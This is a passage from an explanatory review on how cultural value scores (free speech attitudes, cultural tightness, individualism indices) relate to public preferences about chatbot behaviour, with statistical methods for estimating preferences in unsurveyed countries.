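Wanting a strict chatbot also differs from wanting the government to decide what it may write. In a 2025 FIRE poll, 69% of Americans were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. In the international survey, 53% of Americans supported government regulation of AI-generated speech. The polls used different samples, but the majorities suggest some people hold both views.

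### The smallest useful study

Researchers could start by correlating each of the 33 countries' scores for human speech with the share of its people who would let AI create content that offends religion, offends minorities or insults the flag. A correlation above 0.34 would be significant. This would require no new interviews and would show whether the result for deepfakes also applies to ordinary offensive content. But the questions were about what AI should be able to create, and a person could answer no because they want a law against it, want companies to refuse, or just dislike such content.

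A new survey would therefore need to ask people about specific chatbot requests. It could cover the same 33 countries, which already have free speech scores, with 200 people in each, or 6,600 in total. If the share of people who want the chatbot to comply typically varies by 10 points between countries, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. With 100 people per country, the chance would be about 75%.

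Each participant would see five requests, such as a joke about the user's own religion or a poem insulting the flag, with one for each kind of statement in the index. They would choose whether the chatbot should write the text, write it with a warning or decline. A random half of the participants would be told that the user plans to post the text online, and the rest that the user plans to keep it private. If free speech scores predicted the answers only for texts meant for posting, that would suggest people apply their views on free speech to what users publish and judge private requests by some other standard.

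Two additions to the study would take only a few minutes. Participants could answer the eight free speech questions after judging the requests, so researchers could compare individuals within each country. They could also say whether they think AI is good for humanity. If that answer predicted national tolerance better than the free speech score did, enthusiasm for AI would be the more likely explanation for the permissive answers in India.

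## Do societies with strict norms want stricter chatbots?

Cultural tightness, the opposite of looseness, is how strong a society's norms are and how little it tolerates people who break them. We would expect people in tight societies to object more when a chatbot swears, flirts, jokes about the dead or helps someone get around a rule. But researchers have mostly compared tightness with how readily people accept AI or robots, and someone who welcomes AI may still be strict about how it behaves. The closest evidence on norm-breaking by AI goes against the prediction.

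### Measuring tightness

Between 2000 and 2003, Gelfand and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students. Participants said how far they agreed with six statements about their country:

- People are supposed to follow many social norms.
- It is very clear how people should act in most situations.
- People agree on which behavior is appropriate in most situations.
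- People are largely free to decide how to behave. (Agreement lowers the score.)
- Others strongly disapprove of anyone who acts inappropriately.
- People almost always comply with social norms.

The researchers adjusted for some people's habit of choosing high or low numbers and then averaged the answers by nation. The mean across nations was 6.5, and the United States scored 5.1.

| Tightest nations | Score | Loosest nations | Score |
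|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 12.3 | Ukraine | 1.6 |
| Malaysia | 11.8 | Estonia | 2.6 |
| India | 11.0 | Hungary | 2.9 |
| Singapore | 10.4 | Israel | 3.1 |
| South Korea | 10.0 | Netherlands | 3.3 |

Norway is also tight, at 9.5, although its public leads the free speech ranking. A society can apparently have strong norms of conduct and still oppose censorship. (The Norwegian score comes from 252 people in Bergen, so it may not describe the whole country.)

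The six statements are about what the country is like, not what the respondent wants, and they don't mention any particular behavior. A Pakistani who finds everyone around them too strict would still raise Pakistan's score, but might prefer a more relaxed chatbot.

Gelfand and colleagues argue that societies become tight when they need to coordinate to survive threats such as war, disaster or disease. After accounting for national wealth, they found that tighter nations had denser populations in 1500 (a correlation of 0.77), more natural disasters (0.47) and more territorial threats from neighbors between 1918 and 2001 (0.41).

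These correlations can't establish that threats cause tightness. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) provides a before-and-after comparison, using answers from 30,431 people in 43 countries. In the first months of the pandemic, tightness fell slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations. Norms about washing hands, which helped against the threat, became stronger by 0.32 standard deviations, while most other norms changed little. The theory could still be right over longer periods, since cultures may take decades to change.

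Tightness, which is how strictly people enforce norms of any kind, is easily confused with collectivism, which is about whom people have obligations to. The correlation between tightness and Hofstede's individualism is −0.47, so the two share only about 22% of their variation. Brazil, for example, is more collectivist than Germany but much looser. It scores 3.5 on tightness, compared with 6.5 for western Germany and 7.5 for eastern Germany. Tightness is also almost unrelated to the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map (correlations of −0.11 and −0.13), so it might predict AI preferences even where those dimensions don't.

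### Strictness depends on the act

Tight societies are stricter about some things than others. Gelfand and colleagues also had people rate how appropriate 12 behaviors, such as singing and arguing, are in 15 situations, such as a library or a party. Tighter nations were stricter on average, with a correlation of 0.55, so tightness explains about 30% of the variation in nations' average strictness. It probably explains less of the variation for most individual behaviors.

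The Global Study of Everyday Norms used a similar method in 90 societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson et al., 2025) analyzes 25,422 people's ratings of 15 behaviors in 10 situations. Some participants also said what someone who disapproved of an act would see as its main problem. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in each concern the behavior alone does not explain.

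| Concern | Example | Dependence on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 60% |
| Lacks sense | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 79% |

Societies largely agreed on which acts raise which concerns, but weighted those concerns differently. To explain this, the researchers measured "individualistic morality", or how far people put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity when these conflict. For example, they asked whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's family. Average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden and explained 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness across 71 societies.

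The effect differs by concern, so a score that only ranks societies from strict to permissive can't capture it. For an act that is average on all three concerns, the researchers' model predicts that Swedes will rate it 0.28 × 3.2, or about 0.90 points, more appropriate than Ethiopians will, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If the behavior is one standard deviation more vulgar than average, the gap grows to 1.02 points. If it is instead one standard deviation more inconsiderate, and the situation makes it more inconsiderate by the same amount again, the gap shrinks to 0.29 points. For extremely inconsiderate acts, Swedes could even be stricter than Ethiopians.

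Norms about similar acts can also change in different directions. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with Gelfand's in 22 societies and found that, over 20 years, people had become stricter about flirting (−0.34 points) and much more accepting of crying (+0.56). The ratings of swearing had hardly changed (+0.09).

Individualistic morality is a different measure from tightness. It correlates at 0.90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, so it is much closer to the values on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Everyday strictness may therefore follow those values more closely than people's descriptions of how tight their country is. The survey also included questions about tightness, which the researchers left out of this analysis, so someone could compare the two predictors without new interviews. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found in *Large language models underestimate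 and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) that four language models estimated less than half of the real differences between societies, so asking a chatbot about these norms is no substitute for a survey.

### What tightness would predict for chatbots

If tightness alone determined what people want, people in tighter societies would be less tolerant of every kind of norm-breaking by a chatbot. The everyday norms suggest a more specific prediction for each act. The table applies those norms to chatbots, which the survey did not cover.

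| What the chatbot does | Likely concern | Expected gap between Ethiopia and Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Swears or flirts | Vulgar | Large, with Ethiopians stricter |
| Jokes about the user's dead relative | Inconsiderate | Small, or Swedes stricter |
| Helps a user lie to skip a waiting list | Inconsiderate | Small, or Swedes stricter |
| Answers a question about bus times in verse | Lacks sense | Smaller than average |

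Tightness also concerns punishment. Gelfand and colleagues found that tighter nations were more likely to retain the death penalty (correlation of 0.60). If this carries over to AI, a tight public might want to fine a company whose chatbot insults users, while a loose one might accept an apology. Survey researchers would have to ask about such sanctions separately, because norms and punishment don't always change together. In the pandemic study, people's approval of punishing norm-breakers did not change significantly, but they reported punishing them slightly less often.

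What people want from a chatbot may depend more on the setting than on the country. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service chatbot should behave differently. They also argue that norms between strangers depend on patterns of social approval and disapproval. When someone chats alone on their phone, nobody else is there to disapprove. A society's tightness could therefore predict what people want from a robot receptionist but not from a private chatbot.

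A user in a tight society might even want to try a risky joke on a chatbot first, because they have more to lose if the joke offends their boss.

### Tightness and acceptance of AI

The largest comparison of tightness with technology, *Explaining disparities in robot applications among nations and regions* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combined Gelfand's tightness scores for 32 countries and territories with data on industrial robots from 1993 to 2022. Countries one standard deviation tighter had about 0.25 standard deviations more robots per worker (p = 0.08), or 0.28 after accounting for income per person (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that people in tight societies are freer to innovate in robotics than elsewhere because the field has few rules.

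The researchers found the same pattern among American states (0.13) and Chinese provinces (0.20), but these results are less convincing because they estimated each region's robots from its mix of industries. A state with many factory workers therefore gets a high figure even if its factories use few robots. Companies also decide whether to buy industrial robots, and these machines have little social interaction with people. The study shows that tight societies don't necessarily resist automation, but it didn't measure how people want a chatbot to behave.

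In *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services*, Sui, Shen and Zhou (2024) come closer to measuring a preference about behavior. Using more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, they found that tightness makes consumers less inclined to choose humanlike AI services. They attribute this to tight norms increasing anxiety about social interaction. The effect appeared in public settings but not in private, which supports the idea that tightness matters less when no one is watching.

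This result seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that Chinese respondents want more connection with AI than European Americans do, since China has stricter norms than the United States (tightness scores of 7.9 and 5.1). Both findings can be true if tightness makes humanlike AI less appealing in public while a more interdependent view of the self makes it more appealing in general.

In the survey by Dong and colleagues, a country's cultural tightness or looseness did not predict fear of AI either, nor did some other country scores.

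### Reactions to an AI that breaks norms

No published study seems to compare cultural tightness with people's reactions to an AI that breaks a social norm. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* that research on the psychology of technology had largely ignored culture.

The free speech survey of 33 countries also asked about offensive AI content, which allows a rough check. The most permissive publics included India and Pakistan, two of the three tightest nations in Gelfand's study, and the least permissive included Japan (tightness score 8.6) and France (6.3). The results for political deepfakes are similar. Tightness scores average 8.0 among the five most tolerant publics (three have scores) and 6.0 among the five least tolerant (four have scores).

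Data from so few countries can't establish a correlation, but this result is the opposite of what tightness predicts. Enthusiasm for AI may again be the reason, because it can hide how strict a public is. In the following invented example, people in two countries say whether they would accept a polite AI assistant and whether they would accept one that swears.

| Country | Accept a polite assistant | Accept one that swears | Difference |
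|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Loose | 55% | 40% | 15 points |

The last column shows that swearing puts off far more people in the tight country, but the two publics would look equally tolerant if a survey asked only about the assistant that swears. The free speech survey had no baseline question about harmless AI content, so its results for India and Pakistan could have the same problem.

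Evidence on reactions to human-made content is also mixed. Wan and Yao's (2025) review of research on tightness and consumers cites a study in which Americans liked violent comedy advertisements more than South Koreans did, as tightness would predict. But in Davani and colleagues' study of offensive comments, Latin Americans rated the comments as more offensive than people in the Sinosphere did, although the Latin American nations in Gelfand's data are much looser on average than the Confucian ones (tightness scores of 4.8 and 8.2).

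A proper test would ask participants to judge the same act by a person and by a chatbot. For example, a human or AI travel agent could either swear at a customer or reply politely. Participants would rate how appropriate the behavior is and choose a consequence, from none to a fine for the company. If people in tight societies objected more than others to swearing by both agents, they would be applying their ordinary norms to AI. If they objected more only when a person swore, those norms would be a poor guide to chatbot rules. Researchers could run the test in the 90 societies of the Global Study of Everyday Norms, where even a fairly weak correlation with tightness would be statistically significant.

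Developers can't tell how strict users want chatbots to be from complaint counts alone, because people can only complain about behavior they encounter. *Cultural Compass* (2026) tested three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and found that they broke local norms less often for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China and South Korea. More complaints from South Korea could therefore mean that South Koreans are stricter, or just that chatbots behave worse by South Korean standards.

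## How sound are the value scores, and what else could explain a match?

Most of the relations found so far between value scores and AI preferences are weak or based on only a few countries. Inaccurate scores could make these relations look weaker than they are. Where a clear relation appears, as between individualism and people's choices in the Moral Machine, the real cause could be wealth, democracy or experience with technology.

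### The dispute over Hofstede's scores

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued that Hofstede could not describe whole nations from questionnaires filled in by IBM staff. Hofstede replied in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002) that he had measured only differences between nations, and that well-matched groups of employees are enough for that.

This works only if IBM's staff differed from their compatriots in the same way everywhere, which *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) gives reason to doubt. The employees were largely educated and middle class, which made them fairly ordinary in France but put them in roughly the top 5% of Indian society. That might explain why India scored as more individualist than Argentina and Greece. Samples were also small in ten countries that Hofstede added later, with between 56 and 132 people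 in each.

Hofstede's main defense of his scores was that they predict other things. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations with outside data, such as income inequality and spending on foreign aid. Chance can't explain that many, but the count omits correlations that researchers looked for but didn't find. *Claiming too much, delivering too little* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2016) tested a generalization about industrial conflict that Hofstede had often used as an illustration, and found that it had no predictive power.

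Hofstede agreed that dimensions are only constructs and that researchers should drop them when they stop explaining behavior. By that standard, his success in predicting foreign aid is weak evidence that the dimensions explain what people want from chatbots, so researchers need to test that separately.

### A new individualism index

In *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, Minkov, Dutt and colleagues (2017) replaced the questions about job goals with questions on subjects such as obeying rules, religion, fame and punctuality. They surveyed nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. Minkov and Kaasa later added 47 countries using three World Values Survey questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable.

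The United States scored 91 on Hofstede's index but now scores 60, slightly below Japan's 62. The most individualist countries are in northwestern Europe, and the most collectivist are in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. In *Individualism–collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2026) built another index for 102 countries and territories. They found that Hofstede's scores substantially overestimate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia, enough to bias research findings.

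The change affects some of the evidence on AI. Hofstede's scores made individualism a possible reason why Japanese participants in the study by Folk, Wu and Heine were more positive about social chatbots than Americans, but it can't explain the difference if the two countries are almost equally individualist. The four-country study of ethical principles has a similar problem. The match between individualism and the weight people give to autonomy holds only if Germany is less individualist than the United States and Australia, which is doubtful on an index where northwestern European countries score highest.

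The revised scores also have flaws. Arriving late for meetings counts as collectivist, and Minkov and colleagues admitted that this part of their measure was not very convincing. The two sets of questions also produce different rankings, with the Netherlands first on one and Sweden first on the other. Two of the three questions used for the 47 added countries are also indicators on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If individualism and the map both predicted an AI preference in those countries, the two results would mostly be the same finding.

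Researchers who look up a score therefore need to state which version they used. The Culture Factor, the company that publishes Hofstede's dimensions online, switched to the new individualism scores in October 2023, and its *Frequently asked questions* include a question about the drop in the American score. Its online scores still include uncertainty avoidance, which Minkov recommends abandoning because he could not replicate it.

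Cultural tightness also has competing measures. Besides Gelfand's index, *Which Cultural Dimensions Predict Variations in Emotional Conformity?* (Smith, Kirchner-Häusler and Grigoryan, 2025) describes one based on how much people within a country differ in their answers to 124 World Values Survey questions. The two indices are not significantly correlated, so finding no relation with one doesn't rule out a relation with the other.

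### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

The World Values Survey interviews representative samples, so it avoids the problem with IBM's staff. Researchers dispute whether it meets the requirement of measurement invariance, which is that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every country. Signing a petition, one of the map's ten indicators, is routine in Switzerland but could attract police attention in a dictatorship. Two people who care equally about political participation could therefore give different answers, and the dictatorship's score would be too low.

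Researchers usually test for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

1. Check that the same questions belong together in every country.
2. Check that each question is equally closely related to the underlying value in every country.
3. Check that people with the same level of the value give the same answer on average, wherever they live.

Comparing national averages fairly requires all three. Alemán and Woods applied such tests to self-expression values and concluded that the scores were not comparable across the full range of countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) reports that he and Hermann Dülmer had tried something similar earlier, but the questions worked so differently across countries that their statistical models never reached a solution.

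In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) rejected the premise of these tests. They argued that patterns among country averages are real even when they differ from the patterns among individuals. In their view, an index is valid if it predicts the things it should, such as how democratic a country is.

Welzel and others later argued in *Non-invariance?* that failed invariance tests come largely from arithmetic. When nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest answer, there is little variation left to correlate with anything. If half the people in one country have signed a petition and half say that most people can be trusted, the correlation between the two answers can be as high as 1. If only 2% have signed one in another country, where half also say that most people can be trusted, the correlation can't exceed 0.14. An invariance test would register a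 difference between the two countries even if both questions meant the same in each.

This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as proof of misunderstanding, but it doesn't establish that the scores are comparable. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) objects that checking an index against outside data already assumes comparability. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but point out that a biased index can still produce the expected correlations.

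A biased index can still help a developer guess what an unsurveyed public prefers, if it predicts well and the bias works the same way in the new country. But it can't show that values cause the preferences, because the bias might explain why the index predicts them.

### How error weakens a correlation

Random error in the value scores weakens a correlation, just as sampling error in the preference data does. Statisticians call this attenuation:

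observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the value scores × reliability of the preference data)

Reliability is the share of the variation between countries that is real rather than error. Hofstede's and Minkov's individualism scores correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries. If both measure the same trait equally well, each has a reliability of 0.75. If true national percentages typically differ from the average by 10 points, a preference survey with 100 people per country and a sampling error of 5 points would have a reliability of about 0.80 (10² / (10² + 5²)).

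A true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as 0.50 × √(0.75 × 0.80), or about 0.39. Researchers would need about 50 countries instead of 29 for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the new index is perfect and all the error is in Hofstede's scores, a study using his scores would find a correlation of only about 0.34.

The formula can also correct observed correlations for error in the individualism scores. It raises the Moral Machine's correlation from 0.50 to about 0.58 but barely changes a correlation near zero. Noisy scores therefore can't explain why individualism had a correlation of only 0.01 with the use of chatbots for emotional support, although the narrow range of countries might.

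This assumes that the errors are random. If Hofstede's individualism scores are consistently too high for English-speaking countries, the errors can also create a correlation. For example, chatbots may work better in English, and any opinion that English speakers share for that reason would then look like an effect of individualism.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from 117 countries in the two months after its launch. Users in countries with higher individualism scores joined the discussion earlier and were more negative, although the researchers had expected them to be more positive. The study used Hofstede's scores, so the result could partly reflect English-speaking countries rather than individualism. Repeating the analysis with the revised scores would be an easy way to check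 this.

### Individualism or democracy?

Individualist countries also tend to be richer, safer and more democratic, and any of these could affect what people think of AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries to examine how much people accept AI, trust it and consider it trustworthy. These are attitudes toward AI rather than preferences about how it behaves, but the causes would be just as hard to separate for those preferences.

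People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI. A country one standard deviation more democratic than another was 0.70 standard deviations less accepting. The researchers then added Minkov and Kaasa's individualism scores, which were available for 42 of the countries, followed by other traits. The table gives the difference in acceptance, in standard deviations, for a country one standard deviation higher on each trait.

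| What the analysis also accounts for | More democratic | More individualist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.57 | −0.42 |
| Income, age, gender and education | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| All of these and AI literacy | −0.35 | +0.03 |

Individualism looks like a strong predictor of skepticism about AI in the first row, but its effect has disappeared in the last row, so a researcher who stopped at the first would have reported that culture matters a great deal.

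But the last row isn't necessarily right. AI literacy here means knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and whether people have had training. If people in collectivist countries are more open to AI and therefore learn more about it, culture has part of its effect through literacy, and controlling for literacy removes that part. People also rated some of their own abilities in the same questionnaire, so a habit of choosing high numbers could make literacy look more important than it is.

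The result also depends on which outcome is measured. For trust in AI, once the analysis accounts for income, age, gender and education, individualism is significant (−0.46) but democracy is not (−0.29). With 12 predictors and 42 countries, small changes in the data can alter which trait seems to matter. If two traits correlate at 0.8 across countries, the standard error for each is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so a study needs nearly three times as many countries to estimate each effect as precisely.

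Kiss and Rosa-García ruled out some explanations. The relation between democracy and skepticism about AI persisted when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. They suggest that people who live with opaque government decisions may get used to opaque decisions in general, including those made by AI, but they don't claim that democracy causes skepticism.

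Trust in institutions could also explain a match. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of eight European countries in which people in flawed democracies trusted government entities more and were more positive about AI than people in full democracies. A value score that correlates with how democratic a country is could therefore reflect trust in whoever runs the technology.

The cause matters less to a developer who only wants a prediction. But national income figures exist for almost every country, so value scores are worth using only if they improve on a prediction based on income.

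### Uncertainty avoidance and support for regulation

We might expect people who dislike ambiguity to want the government to regulate AI. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) tested this with a 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries. Participants said whether ethical AI needs public policy intervention or the industry can deal with ethical issues itself.

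Before adjustment, people in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance supported government regulation slightly less (a correlation of −0.14). After adjustment there was no relation, but people in these countries were more willing to leave the matter to industry. They also worried more that there would be nobody to complain to if AI caused problems, and those who did were more likely to want government regulation. Wilczek and colleagues conclude that uncertainty avoidance increases support for government regulation indirectly, through such worries.

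The adjustment makes these results hard to interpret. To account for differences in news coverage, the researchers sorted the countries by media system, which produced five pairs.

| Pair of countries | Uncertainty avoidance scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Austria and Germany | 70 and 65 | 5 |
| Denmark and Sweden | 23 and 29 | 6 |
| Ireland and United Kingdom | 35 and 35 | 0 |
| France and Italy | 86 and 75 | 11 |
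| Czech Republic and Poland | 74 and 93 | 19 |

Once the analysis accounts for the pairs, only differences within them provide evidence about uncertainty avoidance. These differences make up less than 5% of the variation in the ten scores, and two-thirds of that comes from the Czech Republic and Poland. Anything else that distinguishes Poles from Czechs, such as religion, could therefore produce the result.

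Leaving the pairs out would not solve the problem. Denmark, Sweden, Ireland and the United Kingdom would then have the low scores, and Poland would have the highest. Czechs and Poles were the least supportive of government regulation, perhaps because they want clear rules but don't trust the state to write them. The analysis didn't account for trust in government, so it can't test this explanation.

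The analysis also treats the 7,855 participants as separate observations, although they share only ten uncertainty avoidance scores. If just 1% of the remaining variation in opinion is between countries, the standard error for uncertainty avoidance should be about three times as large, and the relation with industry self-regulation would no longer be significant.

### Survey language and answering habits

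Translation can slightly change a question's meaning, and the resulting differences in answers might be mistaken for differences in values. Hofstede checked this with 362 managers from about 30 countries, who all answered in English at a Swiss business school. The main differences between countries remained, so translation probably did not cause them.

Language could matter more in surveys about AI, because a translated chatbot reply may also be clumsier than the original. The cleanest test would be to assign bilingual people a language at random.

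Even a modest answering habit can make value scores and AI ratings appear related. If a tendency to agree with survey statements accounts for 20% of the variation between countries in both a value score and an AI rating, the two will have a correlation of about 0.20 even if they are otherwise unrelated.

### Why neighboring countries are not separate evidence

The standard significance test treats each country as an independent observation. But Denmark, Norway and Sweden share much of their history, religion and law, and their languages are closely related. If all three score high on individualism and their publics want fewer refusals from chatbots, that is closer to one observation than to three. Social scientists call this Galton's problem.

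Better value scores don't provide more independent observations. Komisarof and Akaliyski consider Minkov's scores more plausible than Hofstede's, partly because neighboring countries with a similar history get close scores. But the more closely the scores follow these groups of countries, the fewer independent observations they provide.

A rough formula gives the effective number of countries:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*)

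Here *n* is the number of countries, *m* is the number in each group, and *a* and *b* are the shares of variation in the two measures that lie between groups. Suppose the 87 countries in the Moral Machine's analysis of individualism form eight cultural zones of about 11 each, and 60% of the variation in both measures is between zones. The effective number of countries is then 87 / (1 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.6), or about 19. A correlation must exceed roughly 0.46 to be significant, compared with 0.21 for 87 independent countries. Individualism's correlation with sparing more people (0.50) would still be significant, the one with sparing humans over pets (0.47) would barely be, and the one with sparing the young (0.43) would not. The 60% is only an assumption, used to illustrate how much clustering can reduce the effective sample size.

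Analysts can correct for this by comparing countries only within their zone, for example by subtracting the zone's average from each country's scores. This removes everything the zone's countries have in common, but it can also remove most of the variation in values, as it did with the five European pairs. Analysts can also keep the scores as they are and calculate the standard errors by zone, but this is unreliable with only eight zones.

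A third method uses more of the data. The analyst estimates how similar each pair of countries should be, based on the distance between them or the history of their languages, and gives less weight to countries that should closely resemble many others. Two countries with an expected similarity of 1 would together count as one country. Kiss and Rosa-García did not make this kind of correction, so their results on democracy and individualism are probably less certain than their standard errors imply.

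The correction depends on how the analyst defines closeness. The Philippines would lose weight for being near Indonesia if closeness means geographic distance, but for being in the Latin American zone if it means position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A correlation that holds under both definitions is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

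## Can value scores fill in the answers of a country nobody has asked?

Researchers can use value scores to estimate what people in a country want from AI when nobody has asked them. But unless the scores predict preferences much better than they have so far, the estimate is no more precise than a survey of about 30 randomly chosen people.

### Regression on value scores

Suppose researchers have asked people in 20 countries whether a chatbot should refuse to joke about religion. On average 50% say yes, and the national shares have a standard deviation of 10 points. To predict the share in a new country, an analyst can fit a straight line:

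1. Rescale the value scores so that the 20 countries average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the line that best predicts the shares from the scores. If the correlation is 0.5, the line rises by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points for each standard deviation.
3. Read off the prediction. A country with a score of +1 gets 55%.
4. Calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the new country's true share 95% of the time if the same relation holds there.

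The interval extends on each side of the prediction by

t\* × s × √(1 + 1/*n* + *z*² / (*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of consulted countries, *z* is the new country's rescaled score, and *s* is the typical distance of the consulted countries from the line. With a correlation of 0.5, *s* is 8.9 points. With 20 countries, t\* is 2.10. For a country with an average score, the result is 2.10 × 8.9 × √1.05, or about 19 points.

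| Correlation between value score and preference | New country near the average | Two standard deviations away | Three standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value score used | ±21 | ±21 | ±21 |
| 0.5 | ±19 | ±21 | ±23 |
| 0.8 | ±13 | ±15 | ±16 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore narrows the interval by only two points. The prediction for an average country is between 31% and 69%, so the developer still doesn't know whether most people there want the chatbot to refuse. The strongest correlation found so far between a value score and a preference about machine behavior is also about 0.5, between individualism and sparing more people in the Moral Machine.

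Consulting more countries wouldn't narrow the interval much. Even with an unlimited number, it would be ±17, because most of its width comes from real differences between countries that the value score doesn't explain. Halving the interval for an average country would require a correlation of about 0.87 between value scores and answers.

### Borrowing from the nearest countries

Preferences may depend on a mixture of values that no single dimension captures. An analyst can instead look for consulted countries whose people answer values surveys in a similar way, and average their preferences. This nearest-neighbor method requires a measure of cultural distance. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, built one from the World Values Survey answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, adapting a statistic that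 biologists use for genetic differences between populations:

1. Choose questions about values, beliefs and behaviors, and leave out those about age, sex and other personal characteristics.
2. Merge the answers to each question into a few categories, such as "agree" and "disagree". This reduces the effect of people in some countries preferring extreme answers.
3. For each question, calculate how often two randomly chosen people give different answers, first within each country and then in the two countries combined. Subtract the first figure from the second and divide by the second.
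4. Average the results over all questions.

If 30% of people in one country and 70% in another agree with a statement, two randomly chosen people from the same country disagree 42% of the time, and two from the combined population disagree 50% of the time. The distance between the countries on this question is (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.50 = 0.16. It would be 0 if the same share agreed in both countries, and 1 if everyone in one country agreed and everyone in the other disagreed. The average distance from the United States over all questions is 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan and 0.234 for Egypt.

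Now suppose that nobody has asked people in China about religious jokes. The distances in the table are real, but the preferences are invented.

| Consulted country or territory | Cultural distance from China | Want the chatbot to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.057 | 60% |
| South Korea | 0.073 | 50% |
| Hong Kong | 0.085 | 45% |

Weighting each neighbor's share by the inverse of its distance from China gives an estimate of about 53% for China. The analyst chooses how many neighbors to include and how quickly their weight falls with distance, and these choices can change the estimate.

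The distance has to be measured directly between the new country and each consulted country. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but Muthukrishna and colleagues put them 0.261 apart, farther than either is from the United States or China.

Cultural distance uses more information than a national average because it also reflects how much opinions vary within a country. Brazil and Turkey have almost the same Hofstede score for individualism (38 and 37), but opinions vary more among Brazilians. Cultural distance is also fairly robust to the choice of questions. When calculated from a random half of them, distances from the United States correlated at 0.95 with those calculated from the full set, and distances from China at 0.87. But the measure weights every question equally, while a preference about religious jokes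 may depend mostly on views covered by a few questions about religion. An analyst could calculate the distance from those questions alone.

The method also fails where nobody has run a values survey. The 80 countries with scores contain about 85% of the world's people, but more than 100 other countries have none. Measures of geographic, linguistic and genetic distance exist for many of these, but they are poor substitutes because their correlations with cultural distance from the United States range from −0.17 to 0.29.

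### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Political scientists often need to estimate opinion in places where a national survey reached only a few people, such as an American state or a Swiss canton. They usually use multilevel regression with poststratification, which *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) describes in two steps. The analyst first fits a model that predicts each person's opinion from characteristics such as age and education, and from facts about where they live. The analyst then uses the model to predict the opinion of each demographic group in a place, and averages the predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

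When the places are countries, the facts about each one could include a value score. "Multilevel" means that each consulted country also gets its own adjustment, which is small if the country has few respondents. A country with no respondents gets no adjustment, so its prediction depends entirely on its demographics and value score.

The next table shows the second step for an invented country.

| Group | Predicted to want refusals | Share of a typical online sample | Share of the population |
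|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, no degree | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Under 40, degree | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| 40 or over, no degree | 65% | 10% | 45% |
| 40 or over, degree | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| **Weighted average** | | **42.5%** | **55.3%** |

The correction matters because most international data on AI preferences come from young, educated internet users. Without it, the developer would conclude that most people in this country don't want the chatbot to refuse.

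The method requires the number of people with each combination of characteristics, but censuses often publish only the total for each characteristic. Marbach proposes calculating the highest and lowest estimates that fit those totals. In the example, if the analyst knows only that half of adults are under 40 and 15% have a degree, the estimate could be anywhere from 54.5% to 56.8%. When he applied this approach to Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to separate places with higher and lower support.

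A gap of two points is trivial next to a prediction interval of ±19. The bigger problem is that the census often lacks the best predictors. Marbach gives the example of party identification, and for AI preferences the missing predictor might be experience with chatbots. If Kenyans differ from Ghanaians of the same age, education and religion, census data won't show the difference, however detailed the data are.

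### Testing a method by leaving countries out

A leave-one-country-out test can compare these methods using only countries that researchers have already consulted. The analyst sets one country aside, fits the method to the others, predicts that country's share and records the error. After repeating this for every country, the analyst compares the average error with that from simply guessing the mean of the other countries each time.

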